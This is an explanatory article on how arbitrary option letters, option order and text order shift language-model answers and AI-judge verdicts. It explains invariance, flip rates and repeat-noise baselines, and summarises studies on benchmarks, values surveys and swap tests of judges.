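# When arbitrary identifiers and labels change what AI systems decide

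## When should a name or label make no difference?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, screen applications, grade texts and choose among tools. The options they choose among come in some order, each with a name, letter or number. These details often affect the decision, even though in many cases they should not.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) describes how Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, answered a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were A heat, B light, C solar and D electrical, and the model correctly answered A. The researchers then moved every option down one place, so that electrical came first and heat second. The model answered A again, which now meant electrical. Two more rotations put solar and then light in first place, and the model still answered A each time.

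A label effect is a change in a decision that comes only from changing a name, letter, number or tag.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word, part of a word, or a single character such as "A", and its likelihood of coming next is called its next-token probability. To write a sentence, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

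Researchers often score multiple-choice questions without having the model write an answer. They compare only the probabilities of the option letters and take the most probable letter as the answer. After the first rotation of the radiator question, A (electrical) had 56% of the probability and B (heat), the right answer, had 44%, so a modest pull towards A was enough to change the result. The pull could be a letter bias, which is a preference for the symbol "A" whatever it stands for, or a position bias, which is a preference for the first place in the list. In an ordinary list A comes first, so both biases favour the same option. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two by printing the letters out of sequence, so that B might come first.

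When a model writes its answer, the software usually draws each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1 the draw follows the model's computed probabilities, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it answers, so more random draws can affect the answer. Some providers do not let users set the temperature of these models.

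A language model reads its input as a sequence, so some option has to come first, and no order is neutral. A designer can at most ask that the order make no difference to what the model decides.

### Invariance and equivariance

Relabeling invariance is the property that renaming or reordering things leaves the substance of a decision unchanged. Write *x* for the input, *f* for the system that decides, and *σ* for a relabeling, such as exchanging the letters of two options. If the system names the thing it chooses ("heat"), the requirement is

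*f*(*σx*) = *f*(*x*).

If the system answers with a label ("A"), the label has to travel with the thing it stands for, and the requirement becomes

*f*(*σx*) = *σf*(*x*).

This second property, equivariance, means that when labels swap in the input, they also swap in the output and nothing else changes. The two equations express the same requirement, because equivariance becomes invariance once we replace each letter with what it stood for.

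Suppose a bank asks a model whether to approve or refuse a loan, once with "approve" under A and once with "approve" under B.

| Model | A = approve, B = refuse | A = refuse, B = approve | Equivariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | A (approve) | A (refuse) | No |
| Would approve this loan | A (approve) | B (approve) | Yes |

Here *σ* swaps A and B. For the model in the top row, *f*(*σx*) is A while *σf*(*x*) is B, so the equation fails. The model would look perfectly consistent if only the letters were recorded, but its decision about the applicant depends on which option is labelled A. Careful researchers therefore count changes in the chosen option rather than the letter. For instance, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, translate each letter back into its option before comparing answers.

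The same applies to labels that are words. A typed decision model receives a situation and a list of options, each with a short name and, usually, a definition. According to *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), the model returns a selected option with probabilities and no free text. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, observe that a cat named "Dog" is still a cat. If someone swaps the names of two options but leaves the definitions in place, a model that follows the definitions must return the other name.

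A model that draws its tokens at random may answer the same input differently each time, so it cannot satisfy these equations answer by answer, and the requirement applies to its probabilities instead. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) defines order invariance as giving each option the same probability under any two orders, for any question. A theorem in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for labels, that *f*(*σx*) and *σf*(*x*) are equal in distribution. For example, a model that approves a certain loan with probability 0.7 under either layout is invariant, yet two separate calls will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), whether or not anyone swaps the letters between them.

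The definition requires that nothing else change. For a model that answers several questions in one request, a proposition in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) states that reordering one question's options reorders that question's probabilities and leaves the answers to all the other questions unchanged.

The equations also have to hold for every relabeling. Four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so passing a few of them is weak evidence that the equations hold for all. With three or more options, as Ok and colleagues point out, a model can keep its choice under every rotation of the list and still change it when the list is reversed. The choice can also change when the chosen option stays in the same place. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) tested LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text,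 on a picture of a clock with a cartoon character on it. When the three wrong options traded places and the correct one, Mickey Mouse, stayed second, under B, the model's answer changed from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny.

An invariant model can still make bad decisions. One that refuses every loan, for example, passes every test above. But testers can check for invariance without an answer key, which matters for decisions that have none. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. The tester states how two outputs should relate, given how the inputs relate, and looks for violations. The paper's requirement is broader than relabeling, since it covers any rewording that preserves the meaning of a problem.

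### Three kinds of label

Whether a decision ought to be invariant depends on what the label carries.

Some labels, such as option letters, the order of a shuffled list and random ID numbers, carry no information about the things they mark. Such identifiers are meant only to tell one record or agent from another, so a decision that depends on them is in error. But an option letter can carry information, depending on how it was assigned. If exam writers put the right answer under C more often than elsewhere, C becomes a clue, and a preference for C raises the score. Zheng and colleagues therefore measure letter preferences on the assumption that correct answers are placed at random.

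Other labels may carry information. The name of a text's author, or of the AI model that wrote it, can be fair evidence of quality, especially when the reader cannot check the content. But the name should make no difference when the text itself provides enough evidence to judge it, or when the task is to grade the text alone. Because true names tend to correlate with the quality of the work, experimenters often attach false ones to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the work itself.

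Other labels carry information that the decision-maker should not use. A personal name can signal race or gender, and in the records a system learned from, either may correlate with what an employer or lender wants to predict. A system that used the name might therefore predict slightly better. The objection to using it is legal and moral, so an accuracy test will not reveal the problem and may favor a system that has it. People have to add the requirement that names make no difference, whereas for random ID numbers the same requirement follows from wanting good decisions.

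No formula sorts labels into these groups. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) explains in mathematical terms that not every relabeling preserves the task, so someone has to decide which ones are admissible. Swapping "Paris" and "Rome" throughout a puzzle about two numbered train routes leaves the solution unchanged, but swapping them in a question about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer.

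Paruchuri and colleagues met the same difficulty with pictures. They wanted to shuffle the images that came with each question, but 52 of the 70 questions from one dataset referred to an image by its position. They dropped those questions from their clean results. The problem affected only 5 of 200 items in a set of medical images. Order can also be meaningful in lists. A search engine ranks its results deliberately, so a model that favours the top result may be using the order sensibly. If someone has shuffled the list, the same habit is a position bias. Whether a label or position is irrelevant is always a judgment about a particular task, and a study of label effects depends on getting that judgment right.

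### Label effects, repeat noise and leans

Models can give different answers to exactly the same input, so a changed answer after a label change does not by itself show that the label caused it. Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably remove this variation, because providers' systems may contain other sources of randomness.

What separates the two is a baseline. Paruchuri and colleagues sent each question to two Google models six times in one fixed order, and compared the results with six different orders. On the medical images, Gemini-Pro 3.1 gave more than one answer to 3% of questions when the order stayed fixed and to 10% when it varied. For Gemini-Flash 3 the figures were 10% and 14%. Without the baseline, Flash would have looked more sensitive to order than Pro. With it, Flash shows the smaller excess, 4 points against 7. (The subtraction gives an estimate; it cannot tell which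 individual changes were due to the order.)

The baseline has to be measured the same way as the test. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models for one-letter answers using four orders, and repeated the starting order. They then compared pairs of calls with the same order to pairs with different orders.

| Model | Answers that differ, same order twice | Answers that differ, two different orders |
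|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The gap was distinguishable from zero only for Luna. Luna's flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen content changed at least once across the four orders, was 34.2%. This is not directly comparable to the 16.8%, even though it is about twice as high, because the choice has more chances to change across four calls than across two.

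Huang and colleagues got different results from the same model. They used Luna as a "System One" model, which returns a probability for each option in one step and writes no text. Used this way, Luna gave identical answers when a request was re-sent, but shuffling the options changed 13.2% of its answers on average. The two studies used different questions and took the answers in different ways, which probably explains most of the difference. Repeat noise depends on the set-up as well as the model, so a baseline from one study does not carry over to another.

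A real label effect can be either a consistent lean toward one label or mere instability, and counting how often a model picks each letter may not distinguish the two. Suppose two models answer four-option questions, with each question asked in all four rotations of its options. If a model picks the same content every time, its answers fall once on each letter, so only questions on which it flips, meaning it picks different content in different rotations, can make the letter counts uneven. One model flips on 10% of questions and always answers A on those. The other flips on 40% and answers A 44% of the time on those. Both answer A about 32.5% of the time overall, although the second flips four times as often. Ok and colleagues therefore report the flip rate together with the positional skew, which measures how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions are spread across letters or positions.

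A model's answers can change often without an overall lean, or lean slightly but consistently. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, shuffling the answer options changed the result on 25–30% of items for small models, with about as many going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The study interprets this as random responding, though leans that differ from question to question could also cancel out and produce the same pattern. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) collected 29,580 answers to simulated escalation scenarios, each with five options in random order. Anthropic's Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time, about 600 more times than the 20% expected from an even spread. This lean is small but far too consistent to be chance.

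### What is at stake

The most familiar problem is with benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models. Ok and colleagues found that, for about 15% of pairs of the open models they tested, which model ranked higher depended on how the answer options were rotated. A model may therefore score higher because it tends to choose the positions where the correct answers were placed.

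Errors have more serious consequences when people delegate decisions to AI systems. Nobody usually plans the order in which an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions or makes choices in a task, receives its options. Huang and colleagues note that the order comes from a registry of tools or the layout of a page, so an update to either can change what the agent does. Whoever controls the order can also steer the choice, so a seller who learns that agents favour the first listing has a reason to pay for first place.

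Labels matter more in a team of agents, because the agents refer to one another by name or number. Copies of one model also share its biases. If they all see the same list and prefer the options near the top, a majority vote will confirm that bias instead of averaging it out. But identical agents with no labels to tell them apart may all choose the same job, and then they need an arbitrary label to divide the work.

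## Do option letters and option order change a model's answers?

Option letters and option order do change models' answers, shifting accuracy by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 50 points. The effect is smallest for strong models that reason before answering, on questions that are easy for them. It is largest for small models, but it persists in some strong models when a question is hard, when they must answer immediately, or when no answer is right.

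### The answer-moving experiments of 2023

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 language models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA. In their best-known test, they rearranged the MMLU options so that every correct answer was A, recorded the score, and did the same for B, C and D. A model unaffected by letters and order would score the same each time.

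| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

With the options in their original order, gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, led Meta's llama-30B by 14 points. When every correct answer was placed at A, llama-30B scored higher. The position that raised scores most also varied by model. Llama-30B gained most when the answers were at A, gpt-3.5-turbo when they were at C, and falcon-inst-40B when they were at D.

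The models' own choices showed the same preferences. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while gpt-3.5-turbo chose C 32.3% of the time.

### Stronger models and harder questions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU with newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. When the models had to answer directly, accuracy varied between the best and worst letter by 3.6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 8.1 for the large Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. In 2023 the same gap was 13.3 points for gpt-3.5-turbo and 27.0 for llama-30B, though the prompts differed, so this is a rough comparison. Small models still did badly. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 15.3 points, and by 56.9 when the prompt began with five sample questions and their answers.

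Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for most models, from 8.1 points to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 and from 12.1 to 2.7 for the largest Qwen3 model. GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6. The improvement did not carry over reliably to other languages. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 varied by 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B varied by 29.5 in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are nearly immune, but their evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias left to remove.

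*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* gave reasoning models 1,037 questions from past law school admission tests, once in the published order and once with the five options shuffled. With shuffling, GPT-5's score went from 98.8% to 98.7%, Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98.6% to 98.5%. The six larger models each switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on between 0.5% and 6.2% of questions.

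Scores this high leave little room for an order effect to show. The study's counts suggest that GPT-5 missed 15 questions in at least one of the two runs and answered five of those correctly in the other. These five changes may be random variation, because GPT-5 also gave differing answers to about 7% of the questions when it answered them five times without any reordering. Still, five is a much larger share of the 15 missed questions than of all 1,037. The test shows that order hardly matters on questions GPT-5 can answer, but it includes too few questions GPT-5 can't answer to show much about order's effect on those.

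*Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises a study by Tamba that ran into the same limit. Tamba tested four commercial models on every possible order of the options and could detect a position bias only where a model got roughly 60 to 95% of the questions right. Above that range, near-perfect scores hid any effect.

The effect of order reappears on harder questions. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 41 model versions on 60 reasoning questions, such as working out a date or tracking objects that people swap. Each model version was given every question four times: in a base form, with new labels, in a new order, and as an exact repeat of the base form. Reordering changed more answers than the repeat did, by 8 percentage points in one group of 18 versions and by 17 points in another group of ten, all run at temperature 0. For the other 13 versions, whose requests set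 no temperature, the difference was 0.6 points and indistinguishable from zero. Many of those 13 are probably reasoning models, since providers often do not accept a temperature setting for them, but the groups contain different models, so the comparison cannot show what caused the difference between groups.

An unchanged score can hide these effects. In the same study, GPT-4o got 39 of 50 questions right both before and after relabeling, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. An exact repeat without relabeling changed four answers.

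In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested the most extreme case of a hard question, one that the model cannot see. Models were shown only the four options from exam questions for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. The aim was to find out whether they could recognise the correct legal statement without knowing the question. The test also shows how each model chooses when it has little to go on. The table gives the share of answers on each option across about 8,100 items.

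| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5% | 21% | 31% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |

The correct answers were spread fairly evenly, from 29% at A to 22% at D, so most of the unevenness in the lower rows comes from the models. Ovcharov also moved the correct option through all four positions on a sample of 400 items. Sonnet 4.6 chose it 12% of the time at A and 65% of the time at D. GPT-5.6 was right about half the time in every position, and its accuracy varied by less than 9 points. It can evidently tell real law from invented law by the options alone, so it had to guess less than the others, which may be part of why its results look so even.

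### Is it the letter or the place?

In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) moved correct answers from A to D in questions from Chilean teachers' exams and found that some models avoided option D. The move changed both the letter and the position of each answer, so, as they point out, the results don't show whether those models avoided the letter D or the fourth position.

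Zheng and colleagues tried two ways of separating the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. First, they printed the letters out of sequence, for instance B, D, A, C. A bias toward the letter B would follow B to any position, while a bias toward the first position would favor whichever letter was printed there and, over many questions, spread evenly across the letters. Second, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, which leaves only the effect of position.

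The researchers grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and calculated the model's accuracy on each group. The standard deviation of those four accuracies shows how much the model's performance varies by letter. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with the letters out of sequence and 1.0 with no letters. The bias therefore seemed to come mainly from the letters. Some models, including llama-30B and falcon-40B, still had a position bias, but it was irregular.

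In the second test, some of the drop in bias may come from a change in how the models answered. Open models normally reply with a letter. Without letters, the researchers had to compare the probabilities a model assigned to the full text of each option.

By contrast, later studies mostly found that changing the order of the options affects answers more than changing their letters. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) reversed the letters while keeping the options in place, then reversed the list while keeping each letter attached to its option. In 17 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks, the three strongest models they tested (PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5) changed more answers when the order was reversed than when the letters were. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 24% of its answers with the letters reversed and 31% with the order reversed. In Satla and Nagaraj's reasoning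 questions, new labels also had a somewhat smaller effect than a new order (7 points versus 8 in the first group, and 12 versus 17 in the second).

Slightly different versions of GPT-3.5 gave opposite results in Zheng's study and Wei's, probably in large part because the studies used different measures. Zheng's standard deviation measures a consistent preference for certain letters. Wei's measure counts every changed answer, even when the changes go in different directions from one question to the next. A model can have a steady but modest preference for the letter C and also change many of its answers when the options are reordered. Zheng's measure would then capture only the preference, while Wei's would count all the changed answers.

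To test whether models avoid the symbol "A" or the first position, Ovcharov replaced the letters A to D with Cyrillic letters and then with the digits 1 to 4. Changing the symbols hardly affected the avoidance of the first option. With the question hidden, Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. The rate for the last option varied more, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0%. Ovcharov concludes that the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second".

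This is good evidence against a bias against one particular character, but weaker evidence against a label effect in general. All three sets of symbols ran in their usual sequence, so the first option always had a symbol that means "first". Zheng and colleagues had also tried digits and lower-case letters, found about the same bias, and took this as consistent with a letter bias. Only symbols printed out of sequence, or symbols that have no sequence, can separate the effect of the label from the effect of position.

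Satla and Nagaraj asked models to pick any one of four labels with no natural sequence, ZK, MP, RV and QT. They changed the order of the labels and told the models that the labels meant nothing. One version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 valid answers, wherever it appeared. Grok 3 picked the first option in all 50 of its answers, which was RV only 11 times. Label bias and position bias can therefore each occur almost alone, in different models. Models do not generally favour the first option. Across 711 such tests, its share of choices was clearly above a quarter in 266 and clearly below a quarter in 211.

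Removing option letters can also make a position bias worse. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, studied models that write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all of them underused D. When the models wrote the options without letters, the correct answers shifted towards the first position. Tang and colleagues attribute this to letters giving the model a structure that helps it spread the answers out. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, so this finding does not directly contradict Zheng's result.

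Whether the bias comes from the letters or the order of the options makes no practical difference in an ordinary lettered list, but it matters to anyone who hopes to remove the bias by changing the symbols. Evidence since 2024 suggests that changing them will often leave most of the bias in place.

### Why answers flip

Zheng and colleagues proposed a simple model of how a preference for a letter combines with what a model knows. The probability of each letter is proportional to the product of two numbers:

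*P*(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(content under that letter).

The prior is how strongly the model favours the letter regardless of the content it labels. In an ordinary list, the prior also includes any preference for the letter's position. The belief is the probability the model would give to the content if letters and positions had no influence.

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. The prior is 0.6 for the letter A and 0.4 for the letter B, and the belief is 0.45 for X and 0.55 for Y.

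| Layout | Product for A | Product for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = X, B = Y | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 | X |
| A = Y, B = X | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | Y |

Dividing each product by the sum of its row gives A a probability of 55% in the first layout and 65% in the second. If the software takes the most probable letter, it picks whichever answer is at A, even though the model rates Y as the better answer in both layouts. If the software instead draws a letter at random using these probabilities, it picks X 55% of the time when X is at A and 35% of the time when X is at B.

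The choice flips when the prior favours A over B by a larger ratio than the belief favours Y over X. Here the prior's ratio is 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and the belief's is 0.55 to 0.45, or about 1.2 to 1. With this prior, a model will choose A in both layouts if it gives the better option a probability below 60%, and will choose the better option in both if it gives it more than 60%. At a belief of 90%, the better option keeps 86% of the probability even when it is labelled B (0.36 against 0.06).

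Flips should therefore be most common on questions where the model is nearly undecided, and the evidence broadly supports this. In Wei and colleagues' tests, reversing the option order changed 14% of PaLM 2's answers on ARC-Challenge and 68% on a mathematics benchmark where it got only about 30% right. The law school questions showed little effect for the same reason, since the model was almost certain of 98% of its answers and few were close enough for a letter to change.

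When a model has no reason to prefer any option, its beliefs about the options are equal, so the prior alone determines its answer. This fits how Command and Grok 3 behaved with meaningless labels. It may also fit another of Satla and Nagaraj's tests, in which 38 of 43 model versions returned 7 most often when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10.

The equation also explains how gains and losses can cancel. When the correct option and a wrong one are nearly tied, a preference for one letter makes the model answer correctly if the correct option has that letter and incorrectly if the wrong one does. This could explain GPT-4o's five losses and five gains, though some of them were surely random variation between repeated runs.

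The product model assumes that the prior is the same in every order of the options and that the belief about each option doesn't depend on its position. Both assumptions are approximations. Sample questions at the start of a prompt can change the prior. Zheng and colleagues found that llama-30B avoided C without sample questions and favoured it with five. The way a model processes a list also gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

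### Causes inside the model

Almost all the models in these studies are transformers, which represent each token using information from other tokens, a process called attention. In the usual design, a token can use information only from the tokens before it, so the model processes the first option without access to the others and the last option with access to all of them. The same text therefore gets a different representation depending on where it appears. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that this restriction also biases attention towards the early part of the input.

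Position enters a second time through the attention calculation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) writes the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* in terms of

*Q*(*o*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ) · *K*(*o*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ) / √*d*,

where *o* is a vector for what the token is, *p* a vector for where it stands, *Q* and *K* are transformations that the model learns in training, and *d* is the length of the vectors. Moving an option leaves every *o* as it was but pairs it with a different *p*. The weights change, the representations change with them, and so in general do the probabilities of the answers.

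Both arguments show that a transformer has no built-in protection against order effects, but neither predicts which option will benefit. A bias towards early tokens would fit Grok 3, which always chose the first label, but not Sonnet 4.6, which favours the last option, or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which favours the second. Something in training must cause these differences, but most explanations are still conjecture.

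A model's preference for certain answer positions could come from an uneven answer key in its training data. In the Ukrainian question bank, the correct answer is at A 28.9% of the time and at D 21.5%, so a model that learned from many such exams could come to favor A over D. *Maya a1* (2026) studies Laya, a model that scores each option directly instead of writing a letter. In a note in Laya's training code, the developers warn that the scripts show options in their listed order by default, "so the model can learn a position prior".

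Zheng and colleagues studied 20 models and found that models of different sizes from the same family were biased towards different option letters, even though they had learned from the same data. They speculate that the bias comes from an interaction between the data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings. Tang and colleagues, however, found similar tendencies within families when models wrote questions, which suggests some shared origin. The two studies used different tasks and different generations of models, and neither tested the effect of varying the training data.

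There is firmer evidence that models represent the position of an answer internally before they write it. Tang and colleagues recorded the internal states of open models while the models were still writing the question, and trained a small classifier to predict from those states where the correct answer would go. The classifier did better than chance for every model. The researchers then took 200 questions for which Llama-3.2-3B, which strongly favours A, had put the correct answer at A. They calculated the average difference between the states recorded for questions with the answer at B and those with the answer at A, and added it to the model's states as it wrote. At the most effective point, this moved the answer to B in just over 22% of cases, so these states have some influence on where the model puts the answer.

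Patterns in a prompt's examples can bias a model toward a particular option letter or position. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "correct" one. Guessing would score about 25%, so a much higher score means that the model is using something other than the content. They showed five solved examples before each test question. In the runs that moved the correct option, they put it in the same position in the examples and the test question. None of the 13 open models averaged below 40% in these runs, and some passed 95%. OpenAI's gpt-oss referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning, while others, such as Qwen3-8B, followed the pattern without mentioning it. When Nowak and colleagues put a dash in front of every option and asked for the full text of the answer, typical scores fell by between 12.5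 and 52 points. Some models still chose the "correct" option about half the time, presumably from its position alone.

This may help explain why sample questions made Qwen3-1.7B so much more erratic in Li and colleagues' tests. They suspect the samples caused this because the correct answers in them may not be evenly spread across the letters.

### Questions with no right answer

Checking a model's answers to enough factual questions against an answer key will reveal any preference for a particular option letter. Questions about values, opinions or moral dilemmas have no answer key, so people can mistake that preference for a view the model holds.

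*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for cultural values, shows how this could happen. In each question, the model reads about a situation and chooses between two defensible courses of action, which always appear in the same order. The score is the share of choices that fall on one end of a scale, which runs from religious to secular values or from obedience to self-determination. When the researchers audited their questions, they could tell from the wording which option counted towards the score in 141 of 225 cases, and in 129 of those it was the second option.

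A model with no values that picked the second option 60% of the time would score 58% instead of 50% on those 141 questions, and a reader would take it for slightly more secular or independent-minded than average. *GYROval*'s main result is that 20 models keep roughly the same ranking when the topic, role, language or temperature changes. A fixed preference for the second option could also persist through those changes, so a stable ranking cannot rule it out. Didenko and colleagues raise this problem. A pilot that presented the options in both orders found no substantial effect, but they no longer have the details needed to judge how small an effect it could have detected. They plan to repeat part of the study with the options reversed.

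Studies that varied the option order have found effects of very different sizes. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which used opinion-poll questions, reports systematic order effects for every model on the questions with four options.

 

Reversing the order of the options can greatly change small models' survey answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had versions of Phi-3-mini answer survey questions as members of various social groups, and reversed the response scale for half of the samples. After the researchers converted the reversed answers back, the average response still differed between the two orders by about 0.20 on a normalised scale, because the model favoured later options. Order effects also occur in surveys of people, but they are generally modest.

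The phrasing of a question can change the direction of the order effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested models on moral judgements and arithmetic, found that order had little influence on most of them. The exception, gpt-5-mini, leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its answer freely, and towards the last-listed one by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. A researcher who used only one phrasing and one order could have reported either lean as the model's opinion.

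A related problem affects personality questionnaires, which often include pairs of opposite statements. People who agree with one statement tend to disagree with the other. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 questionnaires, in which scores on the two kinds of statement were positively correlated in models (0.61 to 0.81) but negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82). The models were largely choosing the same end of the scale whatever the statement said. If a questionnaire's statements all pointed one way, that habit would look like a personality trait.

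Varying the order of options can keep a model's preference for certain positions from skewing the average, but individual answers can still depend on the order. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* gave every option an equal chance of appearing in each position, so Claude's slight preference for the first option did not favour escalation over restraint. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used a test of social bias in which a model can decline to judge by choosing "unknown". Using one fixed order instead of all three rotations changed the overall rate of declining by only 0.21 points. However, on 7.8% of the questions, whether the model judged someone or declined depended solely on the order of the options.

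## Does the order of texts change an AI judge's verdict?

Swapping the order of two similar texts flips an AI judge's verdict on roughly a quarter to a half of pairs, and on a larger share for some models. The verdict flips less often when one text is clearly better. A judge can instead score each text separately, but the results depend on how the instructions list and number the possible scores.

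An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, usually ones that other models wrote. Public leaderboards use judges to rank models. Developers use them in training, rewarding a model for answers the judge prefers. Companies also use judges to grade the output of their own AI products, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented cases.

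If a judge favours whichever text comes first, the order can decide the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. They could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions by changing only the order of the answers.

### The swap test

A swap test asks a judge to compare the same two texts twice, once in each order. Suppose X and Y are two summaries of an article. In the first call, X is A and Y is B, and in the second call, Y is A and X is B. If the judge may also answer "equal", the pair of answers has four possible outcomes.

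| Outcome | Example: first call | Example: second call | What the judge chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent winner | A | B | X both times |
| Flip | A | A | X, then Y |
| Consistent tie | Equal | Equal | Neither |
| Tie in one order only | A | Equal | X, then neither |

Under the equivariance requirement, a judge must change its letter when the two texts are swapped, so that it still chooses the same text. A judge that always picked the first text would choose a different text after the swap on every pair, and one that picked at random would do so on about half of them.

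Like other invariance tests, this one needs no answer key, because a judge that names X in one order and Y in the other is wrong at least once, whichever summary is really better. (If the two are equally good and the judge has to pick one, either verdict is arbitrary.)

### Four judges and 1,200 pairs of summaries

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran swap tests on summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four models summarised each article, which gave six pairs per article and 1,200 in total. The judges saw no author names. The researchers kept the summaries to about the same length because the longer summary had won 74% of decided comparisons when lengths varied freely.

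Each judge took the test with the article before the two summaries and again with the article after them. The table shows how often its verdict flipped when it had to pick a winner, and what happened when it could also answer "equal".

| Judge | Article placed | Flips, forced choice | Flips, "equal" allowed | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Before | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% |
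| gpt-oss-120b | After | 23.7% | 18.1% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 48.6% | 32.3% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0.0% |

The "equal" option, which lets a judge avoid guessing when it can't separate two summaries, reduced flips in seven of the eight rows. But the judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. If those cases also count as disagreements, the total rose in six rows. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, it rose from 27% to 39%.

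With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1's flips rose from 53% to 70% when "equal" was an option, even though it almost never gave that answer. The extra wording seems to have shifted its choices between A and B. The share of its verdicts that favored the first summary rose from 76% to 85%.

The favoured position also depended on the layout. In seven of the eight rows, forced-choice flips more often favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes before them and the second when it comes after. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first position in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second position in both orders on 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%. Testing this judge in only one layout would therefore have been misleading about its bias in the other.

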